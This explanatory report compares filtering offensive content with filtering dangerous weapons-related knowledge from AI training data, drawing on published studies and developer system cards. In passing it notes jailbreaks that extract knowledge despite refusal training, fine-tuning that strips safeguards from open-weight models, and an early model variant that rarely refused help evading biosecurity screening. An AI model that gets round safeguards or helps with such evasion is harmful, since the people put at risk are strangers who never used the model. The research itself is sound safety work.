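# Filtering AI training data: removing offensive content versus removing dangerous knowledge

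## Two reasons to remove data from a training set

Training-data filtering is the removal of material from the data that an AI model will learn from. Much of it has nothing to do with safety. The raw material is usually a scrape of the public web, full of duplicates and junk, and *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) describes filtering such a scrape as the standard way to choose text for a language model. (The same paper found that large models, trained for long enough, can do without it.)

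A developer may remove data from a training set for two safety reasons. The data may be offensive, illegal or private, and the developer doesn't want the model to produce more like it. Or the data may look respectable but teach the model something dangerous, such as part of what a person needs to know to make a biological weapon. Both practices are called filtering, but they need different tools, and doing one does not accomplish the other.

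### Where the filter sits

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to predict how a passage of text continues. The weights predict badly at first, so the training program feeds in some text, measures the prediction error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A finished model that can explain how vaccines work or write a convincing insult learned to do so from similar text in its training data, not from facts entered by hand. In later training, known as post-training, developers shape how the model behaves and teach it to refuse some requests.

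Developers filter data before training starts. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe a simple procedure they used at Anthropic. They ran a classifier, a program that scores each document for some property, to rate the collected data for harmfulness. They removed every document that scored above a chosen threshold, then trained a new model from scratch on the rest. A classifier can be as simple as a list of words or as complex as another language model. In either case, a developer who later regrets the choice of filter has to pretrain again, which is expensive.

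Harmfulness comes in degrees, so a filter needs a threshold for deciding which documents to remove. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for a filter that targeted biology text with possible relevance to weapons. A word list first flagged documents, and a classifier then estimated the probability that each flagged document was such text. With the threshold at 0.5, the filter removed about 2 percent of the documents in the last stage of pretraining. With the threshold at 0.0105, it removed about 5 percent. Lowering a threshold removes more of the dangerous text but also more of the harmless text.

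### Offensive text and dangerous knowledge

Content filtering removes data because outputs resembling it would be offensive, illegal or private. Capability filtering removes data because a model trained on it could help someone cause severe harm, even if the text is inoffensive. The usual worry is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

Training data may be removed because it is offensive or because it contains dangerous knowledge, and a document can have one problem without the other. A model trained on many forum posts that are full of slurs and contain no information may become abusive, but it will be no better at helping anyone build a weapon. A courteous, well-referenced technical paper can explain a laboratory method needed to make something very dangerous, and a model that learns from such papers may become quite useful to someone building a weapon while remaining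 polite.

A content filter checks a document's surface features, such as its words, what it depicts, and whether it reveals personal details. The check is often very simple. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports that most language model pretraining uses rules that remove a small amount of material, such as pages from particular web addresses or pages with explicit profanity. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists filters for sexually explicit material and personal data, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms to future work. The technical paper would pass all of these checks. A capability filter, which judges documents by what a reader could do with them, would remove the paper but keep the forum post, because nobody can do anything with the post. Both filters would be working correctly, since they are meant to remove different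 kinds of material.

The two also have different goals, since content filtering is meant to change what a model tends to say and capability filtering is meant to change what it can do. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish propensities, such as toxicity or a readiness to comply with harmful requests, from knowledge, and suspect that filtering works much better against knowledge. They reason that a scientific fact is precise and comes from a small subset of the training documents, so removing those documents can remove the fact, whereas a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude. They offer this hypothesis to reconcile their own success with biology text and other groups' mixed results with toxic text, but those groups used different models and data. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, make a similar distinction, treating toxicity as a "fuzzy"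 characteristic and reserving the term "capability shaping" for reducing particular abilities while preserving the wanted ones.

Failures of the two kinds of filter harm different people. When a content filter fails, the person harmed is usually the user who reads a slur, the person whose address the model repeats, or, if the training data included images of child abuse, the children in them. Much of this harm is visible, and somebody can complain about it. When a filter for dangerous knowledge fails, the user may be pleased with the output. The victims would be strangers who never used the model, possibly a great many of them, and there may be no sign of the failure before they are harmed.

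The two kinds of filter therefore need different tests. To check a content filter, a developer can have the model write many passages and count the offensive ones. To check a capability filter, the developer needs to give the model two exams, one on the dangerous knowledge and one on related harmless knowledge, because a filter that deleted all of biology would also produce a low score on dangerous biology.

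The two kinds of removal sometimes overlap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people can use image generators trained on nude pictures to make fake intimate images of real people, so removing those pictures affects both what the model tends to show and what it is able to make. Research agendas also mix the two. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists filters for child abuse material under one policy area and filters for weapons-relevant text under another, but recommends in a single sentence that developers share both, on the ground that no developer benefits from having such content. That seems right for abuse images and outright weapons protocols, but much less obviously right for dual-use text, which has both legitimate and harmful uses. A vaccine researcher, for example, may want the model to have learned from a virology paper.

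Some researchers have a third aim, to filter out text that might teach a model bad dispositions. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) supports this aim by showing that models trained on extra text about misbehaving AI systems misbehaved more themselves.

### Mistakes on rare material

No classifier gets every document right. A false positive is a harmless document that the filter removes, and a false negative is a harmful one that it lets through. The number of each depends on the quality of the classifier and on how rare harmful documents are, and people tend to underestimate the effect of rarity.

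In an invented example, a corpus holds 10 million documents, 10,000 of which contain dangerous knowledge. A filter catches 95 percent of the dangerous documents and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones.

| Invented corpus | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous documents (10,000) | 9,500 | 500 |
| Harmless documents (9,990,000) | 99,900 | 9,890,100 |

The classifier is right about 99 percent of the time, and yet more than nine in ten of the documents it removes are harmless. One percent of an enormous number is still a large number. If *p* is the share of the corpus that is dangerous, *r* the share of dangerous documents that the filter catches (its recall) and *f* the share of harmless documents that it wrongly flags, then the share of removed documents that really are dangerous (its precision) is

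$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,f}$$

When *p* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. To remove more dangerous text than harmless text, this filter would have to flag fewer than one in a thousand harmless documents.

Now suppose the developer lowers the threshold, so that the filter catches 99 percent of the dangerous documents and wrongly flags 5 percent of the harmless ones. The filter then removes 400 more dangerous documents and roughly 400,000 more harmless ones.

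Losing a few percent of a web scrape at random would hardly matter, but a filter's false positives are concentrated in material similar to its target. The text that a filter for weapons-related biology removes by mistake is therefore mostly ordinary biology. Chen and colleagues found that the main harm from overly aggressive filtering was to chemistry and biology.

Real filters make errors on this scale. O'Brien and colleagues tested their word list on a set in which about 36 percent of the documents were targets. The list caught 98 percent of the targets, but only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were targets, not much better than the 36 percent expected from picking at random. The test was hard because much of the harmless material consisted of general biology papers and web pages that the list had already flagged. The list flagged only about 8 percent of documents in ordinary web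 text, though targets are presumably far rarer there too.

Filtering for offensive content can probably tolerate more false negatives than filtering for dangerous knowledge. A few thousand abusive posts that slip through are unlikely to change a model's general tone, but a handful of documents could be enough to teach it dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford mention the concern that models may learn from just a few mislabelled examples. A developer worried about this will set a low threshold for removing documents, and so will remove more harmless science as well.

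### Filtering and the other safeguards

Most of the better-known safeguards leave the training data alone. Refusal training, a part of post-training, teaches a model to decline to share knowledge it already has. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) contrasts this with limiting what a model learns in pretraining. The knowledge is still there after refusal training, and users keep finding phrasings that get it out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one project that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Filtering is meant to keep the model from learning the dangerous material at all. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the experiments of the same name, gives the example of a model that never learned how bombs are made, which can agree to every request for instructions and still be of little use.

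Deployment safeguards are protections around a finished model in use. They include classifiers that block dangerous questions and answers, monitoring of accounts, and vetting of users who want fuller access. Many people call these classifiers "content filters", as does the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but content filtering as defined above screens training data, not conversations.

Unlearning is the method closest in purpose to capability filtering. It tries to remove knowledge from a pretrained model through further training that suppresses a chosen subject and tries to preserve the rest, so nobody has to pretrain again. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) preferred it to filtering for models that companies serve from their own computers. They argued that users could put filtered knowledge back by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on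 a smaller set of data, whereas a company could apply unlearning just before serving the model. However, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) state in *DETER* that fine-tuning can rapidly undo unlearning applied after pretraining, and that filtering the data offers greater resistance.

That resistance matters more when a model's weights are public. Users reach a closed-weight model only through its developer's service, so the developer can monitor what they do and block it. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately, switch off its deployment safeguards and fine-tune away its refusals, and the developer cannot recall the copies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones and describes careful curation of training data as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release. Filtering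 may therefore be the main lasting safeguard for an open-weight model, while it is one of several for a closed-weight model.

### The two exams

The usual test of dangerous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), published by Li and colleagues. It has several thousand four-option multiple-choice questions in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, so blind guessing scores 25 percent. Because a public exam on how to build weapons would itself be a hazard, the experts who wrote the questions used neighbouring subjects, precursors and components as a proxy. Li and colleagues say that a low score is more informative than a high one, because a model that fails probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, while a model that passes may still be unable to combine what it knows.

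Even a middling score on the biology questions needs careful interpretation, because some of the answers can be guessed. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option answers 46 percent of the questions correctly. Three language models all answered about a third of them correctly when shown only the answer options. The researchers therefore also reported results on the harder questions that remained after they removed the guessable ones.

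The companion test is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge in 57 subjects, including law, history and the sciences. The best models now score over 90 percent on it. Here it is used to check whether filtering has damaged a model's general knowledge. After filtering, the WMDP score should drop and the MMLU score should stay the same. But an average over 57 subjects can hide a loss in one of them, and the subject most at risk is the one closest to the filter's target. O'Brien and colleagues therefore report results for 53 subjects with biology excluded and, separately, for high-school and college biology, where a drop would mean that the filter had also removed harmless science.

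## Filtering offensive and sexual material, from word lists to classifiers

Developers were filtering offensive text out of training data years before anyone tried to filter out dangerous knowledge. The best-documented early case is the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, which Google researchers built to train their T5 language model. They took an April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public scrape of the web, and applied simple rules to keep natural English. One rule removed any page containing a word on the publicly available "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words".

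The list originally kept rude words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. A false positive hardly matters there, because the user can type the rest of the word, but a false positive when filtering a training corpus deletes a whole page.

### What the word list removed

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt C4 with and without the word list. The list cut the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, or about 8 percent, but it removed about 21 percent of the words, presumably because a long page is more likely to contain a banned word.

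The researchers then sorted a random sample of 100,000 removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, holding 31 percent of the documents, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics.

Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to disappear than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. In a small sample that the researchers read by hand, 22 percent of the removed pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36 percent of those mentioning "gay" were not offensive or not sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. (The rest, a majority, were presumably the kind of page the list was for.)

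Dialect made an even larger difference. The list removed 42 percent of documents in African American English and 32 percent in Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2 percent in White-aligned English. These dialect labels are rough because they come from a statistical model of tweets, and Dodge and colleagues did not check how many of the removed documents in each dialect were offensive. Documents in African American English made up 0.07 percent of the finished corpus. Restoring everything the list removed would raise that share only to about 0.1 percent, so the list is not the main reason it is so low.

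Word lists also miss a lot, since people can be hateful in clean language. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) mentions another audit, by Luccioni and Viviano (2021), that found significant amounts of hate speech and explicit material in C4 even after filtering. Luccioni and Viviano called for stronger filters, while Dodge and colleagues recommended against word lists altogether. Both recommendations make sense, because the list removed too much acceptable text while still missing offensive material.

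### Classifiers

*Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) describes two common alternatives to word lists, blocklists of web addresses and classifiers. The developers of the Llama 3 models used a blocklist. This method removes a good deal of pornography but does not directly address abuse on ordinary websites.

The best-known toxicity classifier is Perspective API, which Google's Jigsaw unit built to help websites moderate comments. Jigsaw trained it on comments that people had labelled as obscene, insulting, threatening or hostile to a group, and it gives a passage a score between 0 and 1. Lucy Vasserman, a manager at Jigsaw, said in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used it to evaluate their models' output and reduce harmful training data.

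According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI used a word list and classifiers to find documents that probably contained inappropriate erotic text, and removed them before pretraining. This filter was aimed at offensive content rather than dangerous knowledge, since few people worry that a model will learn something dangerous from erotica. OpenAI then shaped the model's behaviour mainly through post-training. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) lists wider filters, which also covered hateful content, violence and CBRN material, but notes that filtering alone cannot deal with harms that depend on context.

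Classifiers remove less text than the C4 list, but what they remove is also skewed. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters on samples of a 2024 web scrape. They identified mentions of people listed in Wikidata, a public database, and counted how many each filter would remove. The C4 list removed 4.2 percent of mentions of Western women and 2.3 percent of mentions of Western men. A classifier from the team behind Dolma, another public corpus, removed 0.9 and 0.3 percent. Perspective removed nearly equal shares, 0.13 and 0.11 percent, but it flagged very few sentences.

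Some of this gap exists because the filters removed sexual material, as intended. Among Western women, the occupation the filters removed most often was pornographic actor. Still, a model trained on the remaining text is trained on slightly less material about women, including women whose work has nothing to do with sex.

The classifiers also differed in what they flagged as harmful. A second classifier, Profanity Check, flagged only 36 percent of the sentences that the Dolma classifier flagged. A developer who picks one of these tools therefore also picks a definition of harm, perhaps without noticing.

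Filters for well-written text mostly don't remove toxic text, though developers sometimes hope they will. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested a quality filter that discarded 45 percent of the sentences but left 69 percent of the toxic ones in place. Longpre and colleagues found that models trained on quality-filtered text produced 7 to 11 percent more toxic output than models trained on unfiltered text. They point to books as a likely reason that quality and toxicity go together, because books contain careful prose as well as swearing and sex.

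### Labelling or rewriting toxic text instead of deleting it

For PaLM 2, its main language model of 2023, Google kept toxic text in the training data and attached control tokens, special markers recording how toxic a passage is, to a small fraction of the text. Google advertised "built-in control over toxic generation". *Down the Toxicity Rabbit Hole* (2023) notes that Google used Perspective scores in training the model. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), a thesis by Tomasz Korbak, cites PaLM 2 as evidence that labelling only a fraction of the data can work well.

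If one marker always comes before abusive sentences and another before civil ones, a model learns to continue each marker with the matching kind of text. The developer then puts the civil marker in front of everything the model writes.

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues compared labelling with deletion in very small models (124 million parameters). To label the data, they scored every sentence for toxicity and put a "good" or "bad" marker before it. This reduced the average toxicity of the model's output from 0.0141 to 0.0011 on a scale from 0 to 1. Deleting the most toxic documents also reduced toxicity, but labelling gave a better balance between low toxicity and general ability, which they estimated by how closely the model's predictions matched those of the much larger GPT-3. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) reports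 that a similar method reduced the probability of toxic output by up to 61 percent, with no loss of accuracy on five standard tests.

The same paper warns that anyone who supplies the toxic marker will get toxic text. That risk may be acceptable when a company controls its model's inputs. Labeling would be a poor way to handle weapons knowledge, because it leaves all of the knowledge in the model and gives users a way to retrieve it.

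More recently, researchers have tried having a language model rewrite toxic text before training. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) applied this to 100,000 pairs of posts from the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for racism and obscenity, aiming to remove the abuse and keep any facts. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) found that rewriting a corpus made models much less toxic but their writing slightly worse. The output can become more formulaic and tends to convey sarcasm less well.

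### Image models

OpenAI filtered violent and sexual images out of the training data for DALL-E 2, its 2022 image generator. Starting with a few hundred examples of each category, it trained classifiers, had people label the difficult cases, and set thresholds to catch nearly all the violent and sexual images, even if that meant removing many acceptable ones. OpenAI reasoned that adding to what a model has learned is much easier than removing it. The filters removed about 5 percent of the images, and most of the removed images broke no rule.

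The filters also changed how the model depicted people. OpenAI compared versions of an earlier model trained on filtered and unfiltered images. Asked for "a ceo", the unfiltered version drew mostly men and the filtered version drew almost only men. The filters had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14 percent and of "man" by 6 percent. OpenAI suspected that the original images showed women in sexual contexts more often, and that the classifiers might also be biased. It gave extra weight in training to images resembling those the filters had removed, which brought the frequency of both words to within about 1 percent of their unfiltered levels. For the next version, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*, OpenAI relaxed the broad filters and added narrower ones for material such as graphic sexual images, partly to reduce the bias against women.

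Stability AI faced a harder version of the problem with Stable Diffusion 2, because its weights were open. The company removed images from the training data if a detector gave them more than a 10 percent chance of being unsafe, a threshold described as conservative in the model card in Microsoft's catalogue. Users protested. According to The Decoder, Emad Mostaque, then head of the company, replied that no critic had explained why it would make sense to release a model trained on both explicit images and images of children. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) announced a new version with a less restrictive filter.

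Mostaque's reply was an argument about capability. A model that has learned to draw naked adults and clothed children may be able to combine the two, so removing one of them from the training data makes the combination harder to produce. Artnet News likewise described the filter as removing the ability to make explicit images, and OpenAI's post on DALL-E 2 called data filtering a tool for limiting "undesirable model capabilities". For image generators, filtering content can also mean filtering capability, because the harm is the picture itself and the filter limits the model's ability to draw it. Filtering offensive text usually doesn't remove the ability to produce it, because a model can put together an insult from ordinary words.

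### What toxicity filtering costs

Longpre and colleagues ran the most thorough early test of how these filters affect a language model. They trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters, each on a different selection of data. For the toxicity experiments, they filtered the documents with Perspective at several thresholds. They then tested how often each model wrote toxic text and how well it could detect toxic text after being fine-tuned to do so.

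The table gives their results for a version of C4 that was not filtered with the original word list. Changes are relative to a model trained on the whole corpus.

| Filter | Text kept | Toxic output | Toxicity detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove documents above 0.9 | 95% | −9% | −0.9% |
| Remove documents above 0.7 | 86% | −24% | −1.6% |
| Remove documents above 0.5 | 76% | −35% | −1.8% |
| Remove documents above 0.3 | 61% | −52% | −5.2% |
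| C4 word list | 79% | −26% | −1.8% |
| Remove the *least* toxic documents | 92% | +16% | +1.4% |

The strictest filter halved toxic output, but it also removed almost two fifths of the corpus and made the model worse at recognising toxicity. The average loss was 5.2 percent, though it varied considerably between tests. The score fell from 91.1 to 90.2 on an easier test, and from 84.2 to 75.6 on a set of examples that people had written to fool classifiers. Hard cases like these would matter most to a company that wants a model to moderate a forum.

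The word list seems less efficient than the classifier. It removed 21 percent of the text, while the classifier with a threshold of 0.7 removed 14 percent and reduced toxic output by about the same amount.

The strictest filter also lowered scores on question-answering tests unrelated to toxicity, by 2.7 percent on average. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that some of this drop may come from training on less text. But that can't explain all of it, because removing the least toxic 8 percent of documents raised the average score by 1.7 percent.

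The researchers used Perspective both to filter the training data and to score much of the output, so part of the improvement may be specific to the way Perspective scores text. They also trained only one model for each setting, which is another reason for caution about the numbers. They concluded that during pretraining, developers should prioritise a model's ability to detect toxicity, and deal with toxic output afterwards.

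### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind WMDP, took that advice further in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They suspected that a model trained on very little toxic text represents toxicity only in a muddled way, which makes the toxicity harder to remove later.

Their explanation depends on how a model stores ideas. Researchers can often represent a concept, or feature, as a direction in the space of a model's internal activity. A model has more features than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of feature *i* as its largest overlap with any other feature:

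$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Here each *v* is a direction of length 1, so entanglement ranges from 0, when the feature has a direction to itself, to 1, when it shares one completely. In a toy model with 12 features and four dimensions, a feature that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the others, and its entanglement fell as the researchers added examples of it. If toxicity shares a direction with a harmless feature, pushing the model away from toxicity will also damage that feature.

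They then tested the idea on real text by training models of about 1 billion parameters on C4 and posts from 4chan. They held the amount of C4 constant and varied the 4chan share from 0 to 25 percent of the data. Next they applied several methods for reducing toxicity. The most effective was steering, which shifts the model's internal activity away from the toxic direction as it generates text. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on one of their two tests.

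| Treatment after pretraining | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferences between answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on 4chan posts was more toxic than the clean model without treatment, but less toxic with every treatment in the table. Strong steering made its predictions of ordinary text noticeably worse, so the score of 2.6 makes the method look better than it is. Weak steering is the better comparison. The 4chan model with weak steering was less toxic than the clean model with strong steering, and its predictions worsened less. Under steering, adding 4chan posts reduced toxicity until they made up about 10 percent of the data, after which toxicity rose again.

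Li and colleagues also attacked the models with 200 adversarial prompts. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded 46 percent of the time on the clean model and 38.5 percent on the 4chan model. The difference is 15 prompts, which could easily be chance. Li and colleagues say their paper gives a "definitive answer" on whether to filter toxic data. That seems much too strong for small models that each took less than 12 hours to train, though the result on steering is large enough to take seriously.

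### Does a model need to know bad things to avoid them?

Li and colleagues think that a model must be exposed to bad content in order to avoid it, and Maini and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view, according to O'Brien and colleagues. Both groups found that models trained on filtered data and then given safety training were sometimes easier to attack than models trained on unfiltered data. The argument is plausible for toxicity, and it fits well with the weaker detection that Longpre and colleagues measured.

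These results do not show that developers should leave weapons knowledge in the training data. Li and colleagues did not test technical knowledge, and their method suppresses toxic output without removing the model's understanding of toxicity. They cite earlier findings that safety training bypasses the mechanisms behind toxic output but leaves them in place. If the suppression failed on weapons knowledge, the user would get the dangerous information. Users can switch off the suppression in an open-weight model, so the most relevant row of the table for such a model is the one with no treatment, where the clean model did better.

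Recognising a dangerous request also takes much less knowledge than fulfilling it. Most people would recognise a request for bomb-making instructions, but very few could write them. A model could presumably learn from news reports and arms-control treaties that some requests are dangerous, without reading a technical method. Rathi and Radford have tested whether models filtered in this way still learn to refuse.

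The need for detection carries over to dangerous knowledge, at least in part. A developer that wants to screen biology questions automatically, or to filter the next training set, may need a model that can tell a dangerous protocol from a routine one. That is a finer distinction than spotting a request for a bomb, and a model trained without the dangerous material might be bad at it, as the heavily filtered models were bad at spotting the hardest examples of hate speech. The developer could keep a separate, unfiltered model for that job and never release it.

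## What frontier developers disclose about their filters

Dodge and colleagues could measure what C4's word list removed because the corpus is public and they could rebuild it. Commercial developers keep their current models' training data secret, so outsiders know about the filters mostly from a few sentences in the developers' own documents. Most of these sentences are in system cards, the reports on abilities and safety tests that developers publish with a new model.

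OpenAI has stated that it filtered weapons-related knowledge out of the training data for GPT-4o and for its 2025 open-weight models. In several other descriptions of their training data, OpenAI and Anthropic don't say whether they filtered out such knowledge. These two companies make some of the strongest models, but they may not be typical of the industry.

### What OpenAI names

OpenAI's statements about filtering have become shorter since the GPT-4o card, which listed several targets, including CBRN material. The data section of the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) has three sentences about filtering. One covers quality and risk in general, and another covers personal information. In the third, OpenAI reports using classifiers, including the Moderation API it also offers to outside developers, against "harmful or sensitive content". The only example given is explicit material, such as sexual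 content involving a minor.

A year later, the data section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one sentence on filtering, and the only target it mentions is personal information. A developer can also discuss filtering elsewhere in a card, such as under biology safeguards, so a short data section doesn't prove that the rest of the card omits it.

In the overview of the same card, OpenAI says it improved Astra's alignment partly through the composition of the pretraining data. That sounds like what Tice and colleagues studied, choosing text to give a model better dispositions. OpenAI gives no details in the overview of what it added or removed.

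In a privacy brochure, OpenAI (2025) says the first step of its filtering excludes whole websites, including those that collect personal data and those known for spam, illegal content or "harmful material". Harmful material could mean gore, bomb-making manuals, or both.

OpenAI gave a fuller account in a form that the EU's AI Act requires. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the company trained on more than 10 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) and more than a billion images, which it filtered for quality and safety. The company also reports removing duplicates, reducing personal information, and screening for content that is illegal under EU law. OpenAI says the screening "may include" keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching (comparing a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files), but doesn't say which of these it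 used.

The most specific disclosures concern copyright. OpenAI used a US government list of notorious piracy markets to help decide which websites to exclude, and it designed its crawler, GPTBot, to skip websites that opt out of training.

OpenAI does not mention weapons-related knowledge anywhere in the form, and its "safety filtering" may or may not cover it. The screening for illegal content would mostly miss such knowledge, because publishing and reading virology papers is legal. OpenAI also lists academic, research, patent and technical repositories among its most relevant sources, and a capability filter would probably find much of the dual-use text there.

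### Anthropic's one phrase

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 is more than 120 pages long and covers ten evaluations of biological risk. Its section on training data has one sentence about filtering, which mentions several methods, "including deduplication and classification".

Anthropic used the same four words for its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June 2026, and again that autumn in the summaries of Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 on its website (Anthropic, 2026).

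Anthropic's disclosures mention deduplication and classification. Deduplication is routine, but classification could mean almost anything, since a classifier can sort documents by language, writing quality, obscenity or relevance to weapons. Chen and colleagues published their filtering experiment at Anthropic between the first disclosure and the second, but the company kept the same wording. Readers can't tell from it whether Anthropic went on to use such a filter in its products.

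| Description of training data | What the developer names as removed | Weapons-related knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4o card (2024) | Sexual, hateful and violent material, among others | Named |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 data section (2025) | Personal information; explicit material, including sexual content involving minors | Not named |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra data section (2026) | Personal information | Not named |
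| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra EU form (2026) | Personal information, illegal content, duplicates, low-quality text, piracy sites | Not named |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 data section (2025) | Duplicates; unspecified "classification" | Not named |
| Anthropic, Claude 5.5 summaries (2026) | Duplicates; unspecified "classification" | Not named |

These documents partly support the claim that developers have mostly filtered content rather than dangerous knowledge. The targets OpenAI names are usually personal, explicit or illegal material. But the table records only what the companies chose to disclose, and they may filter more.

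### Why an omission proves little

OpenAI's record is the best reason not to assume that a filter was not used just because a model card doesn't mention it. In August 2025, the month it released GPT-5, OpenAI also released open-weight models. It wrote in their model card that it had filtered out hazardous biosecurity knowledge by "reusing the CBRN pre-training filters from GPT-4o" (quoted in Goldman, 2025, *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*). OpenAI therefore had a weapons filter when it published the GPT-5 card, but did not mention it in the data section. Readers cannot tell from that section whether OpenAI applied the filter to GPT-5 and thought it not worth mentioning, or did not apply it because it could rely on other safeguards for a closed-weight model.

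A developer can take biological risk seriously without filtering its training data. OpenAI and Anthropic both test for that risk at length, but a company could do all of that testing on a model trained on unfiltered science.

Outsiders also learn little from an explicit statement unless it includes numbers. "We filter CBRN material" could mean removing a few hundred weapons manuals or a large part of virology. To judge the filter, an outsider needs to know its threshold, how much text it removed, and how the model then scored on dangerous and harmless biology. O'Brien and colleagues published these figures for their own models.

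### Evidence from the finished models

The abilities of the finished models offer some indirect evidence. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI set its "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk at whether a model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. It gave GPT-5's reasoning model that rating as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model met the threshold. By November 2026, OpenAI had determined that GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, met it, according to a system card passage quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

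Outside testers also found that Astra knows a great deal of biology. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers tests of several variants, including one with no biological safeguards, and reports that the model was highly capable across the testers' benchmarks.

SecureBio also found that an early variant without the outer classifiers rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. The variants with full safeguards had refused throughout. The whole assessment took less than three weeks. Developers can evidently strengthen or weaken refusals within that time, but they can't change a pretraining filter that quickly.

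These results limit how much any filter can have achieved, but they don't show that OpenAI didn't use one. A filter aimed narrowly at weapons protocols would leave most of biology in the training data, and a strong model might infer some of the removed material from what remains. To measure a filter's effect, researchers need a second model trained without it, which only the developer could train at this scale.

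Anthropic's summaries support the same conclusion. The company assumes that all three of its 5.5 models, including the small and fast Haiku, could give substantial help with known chemical or biological weapons to a person who has only basic technical training. It judges that none of them reaches its higher threshold, which concerns new weapons. Whatever Anthropic removed from the training data through "classification", it still did not judge the models to be below the lower threshold.

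In response, Anthropic puts automated filters around the finished models to detect and block attempts to get this kind of help. The filters for Opus 5.5 are broader than those for the other two models, and also limit access to biology research abilities that people could use for good or harm.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with identical weights but different access, which is the clearest sign of where it draws the line. It offered Fable 5 to the public with additional safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, and restricted Mythos 5 to vetted partners that defend critical software. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a similar arrangement.

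Filtering the training data could not have produced the difference between these two products, because anything it removed would be missing from both. The abilities that Anthropic withholds from Fable's users must therefore be present in Fable's weights. A narrower filter could still have removed other material from both models.

OpenAI describes a similar reliance on later safeguards. In a post about Astra, it lists the layers of its overall safety approach as refusals learned in post-training, classifiers, offline detection and the disruption of threats. The list doesn't include data filtering, but OpenAI was discussing cyberattacks there, so the omission is weak evidence about its approach to biology.

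### Why developers say so little

Stella Biderman, executive director of EleutherAI and one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune in August 2025 that public research on filtering is rare because it takes more time and money than most academic and nonprofit groups have. She said companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have the resources: "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it." In her view, they avoid revealing details of pretraining for competitive reasons and because of concern over copyright.

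Biderman has an interest in the matter, since her organisation does its research in the open and had just published on the subject. The documents above still support her claim about secrecy, but they can't confirm the motives.

Both motives are plausible. Training data strongly affects how good a model is, so a detailed account of the filters would tell competitors part of how the model was made. It would also show that the developer had examined its data closely, which could be awkward for a company being sued by a publisher over the data it kept.

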